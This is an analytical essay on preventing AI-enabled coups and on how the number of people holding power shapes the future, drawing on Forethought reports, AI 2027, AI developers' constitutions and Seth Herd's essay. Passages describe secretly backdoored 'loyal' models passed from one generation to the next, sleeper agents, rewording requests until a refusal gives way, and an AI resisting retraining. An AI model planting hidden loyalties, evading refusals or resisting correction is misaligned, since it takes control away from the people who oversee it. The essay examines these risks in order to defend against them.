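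Forethought proposes adding independent checks before AI is capable enough to help with a coup. No single person should be able to command enough military AI systems to seize power. Orders would go through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a veto for judges. Companies would log how their staff use AI and protect their models against tampering by senior executives as well as outsiders.

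Access to advanced AI matters because people can't check a plan they don't understand. Forethought would ideally give the public access to the systems that are best at strategy and general intellectual work. If that is too dangerous, it would still give access to many people inside the project, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. Legislators could then ask an equally capable system whether an emergency order was really a power grab. Wider access is also dangerous if rivals use their systems against one another.

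The report also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, in case one has built in a secret loyalty. Say that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having done so. An army with one supplier has a 5% chance of being completely compromised. An army that divides its orders equally among three has these chances:

| Part of the army compromised | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least a third | 14.3% |
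| At least two thirds | 0.7% |
| All of it | 0.01% |

Having several suppliers makes it more likely that some of the army is disloyal, but much less likely that most of it is. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the loyal units do. A few battalions can be enough for a coup if nobody intervenes, so the loyal two thirds would need orders, or a design, that let them resist the disloyal third.

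The suppliers must also be independent. If all three use the same company's AI to write their software, a loyalty hidden in that AI could reach every unit, and the chance of losing the whole army goes back to about 5%. Forethought calls this common source a single point of failure.

Auditors would look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and its training code. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of finding a loyalty, there is a 12.5% chance that all three will miss it. That chance can rise to 50% if they all rely on the same test.

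Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because a leader can't cancel some of them alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service, and legislators would probably object to losing their access. Forethought also argues that many would-be plotters may be opportunists, who would try to seize power only if it looked easy. That argument is plausible for someone who never set out to stage a coup, but less so for a head of state who has wanted one for years and has time to dismantle the safeguards.

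### The ten-person committee in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small group with a great deal of power and few outside checks. In the more hopeful of its two endings, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and builds a superintelligence that humans can control. The superintelligence obeys a ten-person oversight committee of company leaders and government officials, whom *AI 2027* describes as having power over the fate of humanity.

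The committee uses that power fairly well in the story, but nobody outside it could have forced it to, so its members would have to restrain one another. If five were executives and five were officials, and each side always voted together, neither side alone could reach the six votes needed for a majority. Replacing one executive with an official would give the officials complete control.

The coalition model implies that a group of ten members with nearly equal power and no way to make binding promises would shrink to seven, because seven of them could expel the other three and would then be stable. The members might prevent this by instructing the superintelligence to ignore any order to expel one of them unless all ten agreed, which would provide the binding promise that the model leaves out. But a member who could secretly change that instruction could expel others without anyone's vote.

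The committee could protect its own members' seats in this way while the rest of humanity had no veto, no court and no way to replace the members.

The scenario's creators forecast this arrangement but don't recommend it. Their *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what they think should happen instead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and they use the time to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep decisions reversible. Several companies in several countries would develop the technology slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would create more independent veto players than one committee can, but it depends on two rival governments reaching an agreement and keeping it.

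### Can AI refuse in place of people?

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, perhaps those systems can refuse illegitimate orders. Anthropic adopts this idea in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It calls the soldiers, officials and citizens whose help illegitimate rulers have needed the "many hands". Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse such help, even if Anthropic itself asks for it.

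Claude's constitution absolutely forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate. It should consider whether the people involved are using a fair process, remain accountable to courts or elections, and are acting openly.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on restricting how people may use OpenAI's models. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. A model that followed these principles would refuse some of the same requests, although the Model Spec puts less weight on AI taking the place of a soldier who would disobey orders.

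AI refusal would work differently from human refusal because copies of a model share the same training. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 10% chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse, and at least one almost certainly will. If 1,000 copies of one model all make the same choice, with a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none refuses. But reliable training could also make every copy refuse, which no army has managed. In practice, copies see different instructions and don't behave identically, so their choices would be neither fully independent nor all the same.

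A plotter can also ask an AI more than once. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and each new wording has an independent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. An officer who tried 300 times to recruit soldiers for a coup would almost certainly be reported. Refused requests to an AI should also alert other people, which is one reason to keep logs and have people outside the plotter's control review them.

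Having several AI suppliers makes it harder to rely on models refusing to help with a plot. If any one of three models is good enough for the plot, and each independently refuses with a probability of 90%, the chance that all three refuse is only 73%. More suppliers protect an army against one secretly disloyal model, but they also give a plotter more chances to find a compliant one. Common rules would reduce that risk, as long as no supplier could gain business by ignoring them.

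### Who controls the training?

The main objection is that whoever trains the AI also controls whether it refuses. A chief executive might use an internal version without safety training, or retrain the public one. Forethought describes a more gradual method, in which a chief executive orders AI researchers to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation helps build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until the armed forces are using a model that has it. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models with a hidden goal that they act on only when an opportunity arises, so the idea isn't purely speculative.

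An AI's refusal may last only until someone changes its training. Making the AI resist retraining would close this gap but create a worse one, because nobody could correct its values if they turned out to be bad. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to object openly or decline to take part, but not to use deception or sabotage to prevent legitimate correction. This is a reasonable protection against misaligned AI, but it leaves the first gap open.

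One reply is that the chief executive would still need help to retrain the models. If the AI systems doing the research refuse to insert secret loyalties, the chief executive needs a compliant model or human engineers to do it, and either could leave evidence. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse this work and restricting access to models without safeguards. Each generation of models without secret loyalties could then help protect the next. This protection has to start early, because a generation that already has secret loyalties would pass them on.

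The person who trains an AI may also be different from the person who wants to misuse it. A president who buys AI from a private company can't retrain it without the company's cooperation, and a company chief can't command an army without a government that deploys the company's models. An AI's refusal to help is therefore a better check on customers than on developers. It is weakest when one person controls both the AI's training and its use, as the head of a single government project might, or when officials can force a company to retrain its models.

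Threshold control could also restrain the developer, if retraining a leading model or using a version without safeguards required the agreement of three out of five keyholders. Some of the five could come from a court, a legislature and an outside auditor. They would need good enough AI of their own to understand what they were approving. They would also need secure positions, because a chief executive who could replace three of the keyholders would control the decision to retrain the model.

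## Does the future get better as more people hold power?

Keyholders and vetoes can stop powerholders from doing harm, but the future also depends on what good the powerholders choose to do. *The value of moral diversity* (Forethought, April 2026) estimates how much of the best achievable future groups of different sizes would bring about. It defines "best" by the correct moral system, which it takes to be whatever its author would endorse after reflection. It also assumes that value is linear, so that twice as many flourishing societies are twice as good.

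### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

The main model, which Forethought credits to the philosopher William MacAskill, has three types of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, are committed to the correct values. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
- Rivals also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
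- Easygoers want a limited amount. They might care about a pleasant human society in the Milky Way and very little about anything further away.

Suppose the powerholders start with equal wealth and auction off the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones, which are cheap and far more numerous. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. If there were no rivals, a single bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers would get nearly all the resources.

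Let each powerholder have a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. If the group contains neither, the model counts the future as worth zero. If it contains at least one, each bidder for the distant galaxies is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the bodhisattvas' expected share. Expected value is this share times the chance that the group has at least one bodhisattva or rival:

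$$V(N) = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

Forethought's example sets both rates at 1 in 10,000. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

| Powerholders (N) | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |

Beyond about 10,000 people, a larger group mostly makes the result more predictable, because the actual share of bodhisattvas gets closer to the average.

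Trade accounts for nearly all of this gain. If each powerholder got an equal slice of the universe and couldn't trade it, the expected value would be 0.0001 however many powerholders there were, because the average proportion of bodhisattvas in a random group doesn't depend on its size.

The same point came up in a discussion of *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. They argue that when few people have power, the correct moral views are less likely to be represented among them. A commenter replied that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who hold those views, so concentration only increases the variance in their share of power. On this view, concentration lowers expected value only if having 10% of power in good hands is less than ten times as good as having 1%. Someone replying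 for the essay said that this was the intended argument.

### How rare are bodhisattvas and rivals?

Forethought estimates the share of people who would be bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. It guesses that 0.1% to 50% of people would be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10% to 50% of those people would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of the people who meet both conditions would start from the right intuitions. The low guesses multiply to 1 in a million and the high ones to 1 in 4.

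With such a wide range, no single group size is clearly large enough. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million, and that rivals are exactly as common as bodhisattvas. Averaging the formula over those six cases gives:

| Powerholders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 |
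| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.50 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of people who hold power adds roughly 0.08 to the value of the future, up to about a million people. Going from 10 people to 100 therefore adds as much value as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes 90,000 more people instead of 90. This is the main reason Forethought worries most about coups by small groups.

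The result depends heavily on rivals being rare. If 10% of people are rivals and 1 in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected value can never rise above 0.001, and it nearly reaches that limit with 50 people. A figure of about 10% follows from a guess in the other essay. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if 1 person in 10,000 is altruistic, altruists might make up about 1 in 1,000 of the people whose preferences are roughly linear, meaning that they always want more. That implies that about a tenth of all people have roughly linear preferences, and most of them would be rivals.

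Extreme wealth could push the proportion higher. Once people have all the ordinary comforts they want, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they don't tire of, which could be more copies of themselves or more galaxies to own. Moorhouse and MacAskill find little sign so far that getting richer makes people more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

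### One person who could ruin everything

Forethought then adds destroyers, people who would wipe out most of the future's value if they could. A destroyer might start a wasteful race to claim space, or set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. A destroyer might not want this outcome but could threaten it to extort concessions from the others.

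If a single destroyer reduces the value to zero, and each powerholder is one with probability d, the formula becomes

$$V(N) = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[(1-d)^N-(1-d-p-q)^N\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the group has no destroyer. The second removes the cases where it has no bodhisattva or rival either. A larger group now helps only up to a point, at approximately

$$N^{*} = \frac{1}{p+q}\ln\left(1+\frac{p+q}{d}\right)$$

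Forethought's "wild guess" puts d somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million. With bodhisattvas and rivals each at 1 in 10,000, the formulas give:

| Destroyer rate | Best number | Value at best number | Value with 1 million | Value with 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 27,000 | 0.48 | 0.18 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

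Making destroyers ten thousand times rarer raises the best number only ninefold. Forethought's own estimate, averaged over its guesses, is about 10,000.

These figures assume that one person is definitely able to destroy everything, which Forethought considers rather unlikely. The others could see the danger coming and, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment not to destroy everything. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody could stop a person who tried, and that one person in a million would try. The best number of people to hold power is then about 38,000, with an expected value of 0.50. Giving power to all eight billion people would lower the expected value to 0.45, while giving it to ten would lower it to 0.001, so on these assumptions choosing far too few people is much worse than choosing far too many.

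That conclusion depends on a questionable way of scoring the outcomes. The model gives a universe run entirely by easygoers, with a happy human civilisation in one galaxy, the same score of zero as a universe that somebody has destroyed. Suppose instead that the happy galaxy is worth 0.1, and that there is a 90% chance that a destroyer couldn't be stopped. Ten people would probably produce the happy galaxy, for a value of about 0.1, while eight billion would almost certainly include a destroyer and achieve at most 0.06. Forethought accepts that value may not be linear and thinks this would probably strengthen the case for many powerholders, but it could weaken that case when one person can ruin everything.

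### Things that everyone wants a little

If rivals are common, a few bodhisattvas can't achieve much, and the case for many powerholders needs another argument. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term moral public good for something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming. Milton Friedman described the idea, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later gave it this name.

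Christiano gives the example of a kingdom with 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. A coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but each noble cares about any one peasant only a millionth as much as he cares about himself. A noble therefore values giving a coin to a peasant only a hundredth as much as keeping it, so he won't donate. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants get 1,000 coins, which he values ten times as much as the one he loses, so he will vote for the tax.

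The example works for a wide range of charitable concern among the nobles, which counters the objection that it is contrived because they are only just charitable enough to support redistribution. A noble could care almost 100 times as much and still not donate, or just over a tenth as much and still support the tax. This range is a factor of a thousand, equal to the number of nobles, and it would be wider with more nobles.

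Suppose a dollar spent on your own projects is worth 1 to you, and a dollar spent on the shared good is worth m. If N people each switch a dollar to the shared good, you give up 1 and get mN, so you gain only when N is more than 1/m. People who care a thousand times more about their own projects than about the shared good would break even with 1,000 participants and get a thousand times as much value with a million.

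Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. If so, ten people have a 1 in 6 chance of being enough, 1,000 people have an even chance, and a million are always enough. Forethought doubts that m is often below one in a million, partly because people might not be able to tell such a weak preference from having none.

But Forethought has described a case where a million people would be far too few. In it, ten billion people own $100 trillion and care about ordinary comforts, simulated copies of themselves and a good that everyone values. Each person values spending on their own copies 5 billion times as much as spending on the shared good.

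| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The shared good would receive nothing unless at least 5 billion people took part. Forethought considers ratios in the billions "somewhat plausible" and ratios in the thousands or millions quite plausible. Its upper estimate of the best number of powerholders, one million, therefore depends partly on a guess about how weak a moral preference can be.

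### Getting people to pay

People who benefit from a shared good would rather others paid for it. Forethought models a voluntary contract among 1,000 people who each value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects. If 90% of them sign, each signer pays $1 and gets a benefit worth $9. Everyone would be better off if the contract took effect, but many people hope to benefit without signing, and it has only a 33% chance of doing so. With 100 million people who each value the good 0.001% as much as their own projects, the chance falls to one in 100,000, even though each signer would get a benefit worth $900 for $1.

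A contract that needs every signature removes the temptation to leave contributing to others, but it fails if one person refuses. If each person has a 99.9% chance of signing, a group of ten succeeds 99% of the time, a group of 1,000 succeeds 37% of the time, and a group of a million practically never does. Better technology might not help, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the good the contract would fund, to avoid being asked to pay. Forethought therefore prefers one government, or a few, that can tax people for goods they vote for.

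It is also unclear how much people want these goods. One commenter on moral public goods pointed out that if donors truly wanted extreme poverty to end, they would try harder to organise joint contributions. They may give mostly to feel or look like good people. If so, m is smaller than we would infer from donations, and pooling needs more people.

Without coordination, spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose that satisfaction rises with the square root of spending, and that people care a tenth as much about the shared good as about their own projects. Forethought's equations then give these shares of total wealth spent on the shared good:

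| Powerholders | If each decides alone | If they coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 99% |

One very rich person runs out of good ways to spend money on themselves sooner than 10,000 moderately rich people do, so a larger group spends more of its total wealth on personal projects unless its members agree to give jointly. Under such an agreement, each dollar that one member gives up also brings in dollars from the others, which outweighs the pull towards personal spending.

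Having more powerholders doesn't always produce more of the shared good. Suppose people want one unit of wealth for themselves, value it a thousand times as much as a unit of the shared good, and have no further use for personal spending. From a total of 1,000 units, a sole ruler keeps one and gives 999. If 500 people hold the same total, each keeps one, and the shared good gets only 500, even if they coordinate. People might also spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes whatever the results, which Forethought thinks is roughly how they behave today. In that case, neither the number of powerholders nor coordination makes any difference.

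Another possibility, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), would make the number of people who hold power on Earth almost irrelevant. It starts from the idea that a very large universe probably contains many decision-makers who reason as we do. Someone who funds a widely valued good then has evidence that the others are doing the same, and can count their contributions as part of the benefit of funding it. On this reasoning, even a sole dictator could find the good worth funding, and nobody would gain by free-riding. But it would influence only a dictator who accepted an unusual theory of decision-making, so it is a weak reason to be relaxed about dictators.

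Finally, a good that many people want may not be worth having. People might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer a deal with fewer people. Someone who values the good of their nation 100 times as much as the good of everyone would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide.

### What powerholders might learn from one another

So far we have assumed that each person's values develop separately. But powerholders may also change one another's minds, and Forethought gives two arguments that this favours a larger group.

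The first concerns disagreement among equals. A sole ruler, or a small group with a single ideology, may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on their approval. Powerholders who don't depend on one another can argue back. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from 1 to between 10 and 100, or from adding a second faction, as when company executives and government officials seize power together. The benefit depends on the powerholders spending time with one another, and each could instead retreat to friends and flattering AI.

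The second argument is about powerholders who champion rare values. Perhaps nearly everyone cares only about conscious experience, but there is another kind of good that they would also want if they understood it. A powerholder who already cares about it could use AI to develop the idea and then persuade the others.

Nguyen and Bailey make a similar argument about ordinary life in *Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (2025), an outline of a paper in progress. A society with both warriors for justice and kind, empathetic people may be more likely to reach the right moral answer. As *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) summarises their view, unusual moral visions will mostly be mistaken, but society may eventually recognise a few as real advances, such as the early opposition to slavery.

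The slavery example also poses a difficulty for Forethought's version, because enslaved people and many early abolitionists had little power, yet their ideas spread. Forethought replies that people without power in an AI-run world may lack the computing resources to develop their ideas, may be afraid to offend the people they depend on, and may be ignored.

Champions would also be unnecessary if at least one powerholder was what Forethought calls a superreflector, someone who orders AI to make the strongest case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. At the lowest rate, a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance of including a superreflector, so this argument gives little reason to have many more than 10,000 powerholders.

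### Ten allies are fewer than ten strangers

All these numbers are based on a random mix of people, which a coup would not produce. If the effective number is calculated by outlook instead of by votes, it is about 1.2 for ten coup leaders when nine of them think alike, and exactly 1 when all ten do.

In the bodhisattva model, if 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva, a group of ten strangers has a 0.1% chance of including at least one. For ten close associates, the chance is barely higher than the 0.01% for a single person. Forethought thinks the problem is less serious when power passes to a much broader group, such as everyone who owns capital.

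The way people get power can also select for bad values, so that p and q differ from the rates in the population. If people who seize power are a tenth as likely as others to be bodhisattvas and just as likely to be rivals, the upper limit in the first model falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Adding more people who got power the same way would not raise the result above 0.09.

### Trade, threats and votes

The models depend on powerholders with different values making deals with one another, which is known as moral trade. An early example comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate them because of the suffering they contain. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so if they are equally strong, a fight is worth 50 to each on average. But if the ecologists care mainly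 about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals, the two sides may find a compromise that both value at more than 50.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to make such deals easier by enforcing contracts and finding bargains that people would miss. They call two views resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

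Such bargains are harder to find when both sides have linear preferences and want very specific things. Even if two such people found a plan nearly perfect for both, each would do at most twice as well, because each already had half the resources. A hundredfold gain would need a plan nearly ideal for 100 different value systems at once. Similar values can make a deal harder. For example, two believers who each want the universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

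People who can trade can also make threats. Alice, who doesn't care about animals, could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to produce, a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the future's value. A reply to a comment on their essay added that harm, like good, could grow with the number of actors. In the bodhisattva model, only destroyers make threats. Including ordinary extortion would lower the model's best number of actors, but nobody has estimated by how much.

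Whether more powerholders make the future better also depends on how they make decisions. In the auction, one bodhisattva among 10,000 people can buy distant galaxies that the others don't want. If the 10,000 instead decided everything by majority vote, she would have only one vote, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority can ban things that it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. Moral public goods, by contrast, need a government that can make everyone contribute. The two arguments for having many powerholders therefore call for different institutions, and a society that wanted both benefits would have to tax people for shared goods while leaving them enough property and freedom to trade.

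Despite these obstacles, trade makes MacAskill much more optimistic. He used to think that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value on average. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### If most people would come to agree

The case for many powerholders would be much weaker if most people would reach the correct values anyway, because a dictator then probably would too. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't believe most people would, though they report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts did. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may end once AI can supply them in abundance and people have to choose what to do next. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they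 do more, just as two walkers who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Whether or not there are moral facts, they also expect people to disagree. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there aren't, nothing guides people to the same answers about which experiences are best or how to weigh pleasure against knowledge. Two people could both become utilitarians, committed to producing as much happiness as possible, and still want completely different universes because they disagreed about what happiness is.

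But ten people could be much better than one even if agreement is fairly common. At the highest rate in Forethought's range, 1 person in 4 would become a bodhisattva. If there are no rivals, one random person then achieves an expected value of 0.25, and ten achieve 0.94. The number of people stops mattering only if nearly everyone would become a bodhisattva.

The model also doesn't need to assume a single correct morality. Anyone can replace "correct" with the values they would hold after reflection, and p becomes the proportion of people who would come to share those values. People with common values have little to fear from a small random group, since it would probably include someone who agreed with them. They would have much more reason to want a large group if only one person in 100,000 would share their values.

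## What would one person do with uncontested control, and would it be better than no human control?

History gives people good reason to fear a single ruler of the world. Seth Herd's essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026) argues that history is a poor guide to someone with sole control of an obedient superintelligence, because that person would be safe and could learn almost anything by asking. No past ruler was completely safe, and few knew what was really happening in their own countries.

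### Why a secure ruler might be kind

Herd blames most past cruelty on rulers' circumstances. They competed for power, and a king who lost his throne could expect torture or death for himself and his family. They wanted things that only other people's labour or land could supply. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalised the Congolese for rubber. They also acted on bad information, because advisers told them what they wanted to hear. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd thinks famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people under dictators as malice has, though he notes that the figure depends on how one counts deaths that a ruler accepted but didn't want.

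A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and no reason to rely on frightened advisers. Generosity would also cost little. If AI made the world economy 100 times larger and one person owned all of it, giving away 1% would provide everyone with about $14,000 a year, which is today's average output per person. Herd points out that most people give little to strangers but few give nothing.

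Herd also expects the ruler to become a better person, because he thinks people grow when they feel secure, hear criticism and have honest advisers. The ruler would hear himself called a tyrant and would probably ask the AI whether his critics had a point. Herd thinks that after decades or centuries of this, most people in the ruler's position would want others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. When a commenter doubted that rulers would improve, Herd replied that they wouldn't have to, because a ruler with slightly more goodwill than ill will could just tell the AI to make people's lives better.

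Herd puts the chance that one ruler would bring about a good or very good future at 90% to 99%. He puts the chance of a horrible one, under the people most likely to gain control, at 1% to 10%. He admits that these are guesses, that he has spent limited time on the question and has found almost no other close analysis of it. His knowledge of late Russian serfdom, the historical case he discusses at most length, comes entirely from asking two AI models. He would rather nobody built superintelligent AI yet, and he defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks it would be even more dangerous for many people to have their own superintelligent systems.

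Herd calls a future good if, roughly, the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. This is a much lower standard than Forethought's, under which a universe with one happy galaxy scores about zero. So someone could accept Herd's odds and still agree with Forethought that a single ruler would waste nearly everything.

### Objections to the kind ruler

Herd developed the essay during a written debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, who thinks that people suffer more the less power they have over their ruler. Leopold was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, so his character can't explain the difference. But his incentives also differed, since he wanted rubber only from the Congolese. cousin_it accepts that a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need to exploit anyone, but replies that the early United States didn't need Native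 Americans either. But settlers wanted Native Americans' land, so this example isn't decisive.

A further argument from cousin_it is that a ruler who needs nothing from people may have no particular use for them. He could create new creatures that he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest, and nobody could stop him. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone.

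Another critic, commenting under Herd's essay, called the argument "wishful thinking". The critic wrote that ordinary evil is the willingness to do someone great harm for a small gain, so it is no comfort that past rulers had something to gain. Herd answered that a superintelligence would leave a ruler with no profit to make from hurting people. That is a good answer for harm done to get rubber or land, but people also hurt others to be obeyed, admired or avenged, and wealth doesn't remove those motives. Herd himself lists a ruler's desire for adulation among the risks, though he thinks it might be a minor drawback in an otherwise excellent world.

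One commenter doubted that comfort leads to moral growth. People often examine their lives because something feels wrong, and only after distractions have stopped working. A superintelligence could supply better distractions forever. The commenter imagined giving one to a three-year-old. Few people would expect him to grow up wise if he got whatever he asked for and never faced a challenge unless he requested it.

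Herd finds it hard to believe that a ruler would choose a dull future and never change his mind. Given unlimited time, even a small yearly chance of asking for moral guidance becomes a near certainty. But the ruler might make a different request first, such as a change to his own mind that removed his curiosity. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of asking for guidance and a 2% chance of making a request that permanently rules it out. The chance that he ever asks for guidance is then only about one in three, however long he lives.

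Herd expects a superintelligence to flatter the ruler only if he asks it to, and thinks asking would be an act of weakness that the ruler couldn't easily forget. cousin_it replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions and will therefore tell their AI to be sycophantic. This matters because the ruler is supposed to improve through honest advice.

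Honest advisers could also lead the ruler in very different directions. One AI might point out contradictions in what he said, while another might tell him, truthfully, that he would feel happier if he took up Confucianism or Scientology. After a century of such conversations, his values might depend as much on who trained the AI as on his own character.

Finally, the ruler wouldn't be a random person. In an earlier post, *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI*, Herd wrote that people who run things like AI projects enjoy power, and that anyone who doesn't enjoy it enough soon loses it to someone who does. He thinks that fewer than 1% of people, and maybe far fewer, are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. The effect of this depends on how overrepresented they are:

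| Share of people who would be horrible rulers | 10 times as likely to gain power | 50 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% chance of a horrible ruler | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 34% |

Herd's range of 1% to 10% is therefore consistent with horrible people being about ten times as likely as others to gain power. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably depends on how the ruler takes power. A violent coup would favour ruthless people more than an election would.

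### Does power change people or reveal them?

The most direct evidence on whether power corrupts comes from experiments that give people power at random, because this separates the effects of having power from the traits of people who seek it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Some options raised the leader's pay but lowered the group's total. The participants came from a Swiss university, according to Government Executive (2014), and the researchers chose the leaders at random.

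In the first study, with 478 people, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers or more options. The second study followed 240 people over time and measured their personalities and hormones. Honest people made fewer selfish decisions at the start, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone. Mead (2018) suggests that the link is narcissism, particularly a sense of entitlement that grows as people gain power.

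These results count against Herd, but other research on power is less consistent. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had temporarily made to feel more or less powerful. Overall, feeling powerful had no significant effect on how helpful or generous people were.

However, when other people could see their behaviour, people who felt powerful were more generous than those who didn't, by 0.75 standard deviations. When it was hidden, they were less generous by 0.37, although the margin of error just includes zero. These figures rest on only 10 and 13 results respectively. If they are right, powerful people behave well partly to protect their reputations. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to protect his, unless he cared about being liked for its own sake.

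Studies that compare power with status, meaning the respect a person gets from others, disagree about which leads to better behaviour. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) combined 132 samples and found more unethical behaviour among people with power and less among people with status. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), experiments with 824 people found that those in powerful roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help others or prevent harm, even if it damaged their own reputation. In another study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game. This last result contradicts the pattern Zhu and colleagues found for hidden behaviour, but it comes from one small sample.

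Some of the early findings have also become weaker with repetition. *When those who know do share* describes experiments on whether powerful people keep useful information from their group:

| Experiment | Participants | Items shared, low power | Items shared, high power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 123 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 185 | 1.71 | 1.37 |

The gap was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second, and it was smaller still in the third. It also narrowed or disappeared when participants had a group goal.

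Research on wealth followed a similar course, and it bears on Herd's claim that security makes people kinder. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience* describes seven well-known Berkeley experiments in which people of higher standing were more likely to lie in negotiations and cheat in a game. Those experiments mostly compared social classes. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that a later and much larger review found people of higher social class to be more generous and cooperative, as Herd would expect, but only slightly.

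The results may be mixed because power amplifies traits people already have. *Out of Control!?* reviews evidence for this effect. In one study it covers, people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when thinking about themselves as individuals than when thinking about their relationships with others. If power works this way, it might make a kind ruler kinder and a cruel one crueller, so it would matter even more which sort of person tends to gain control.

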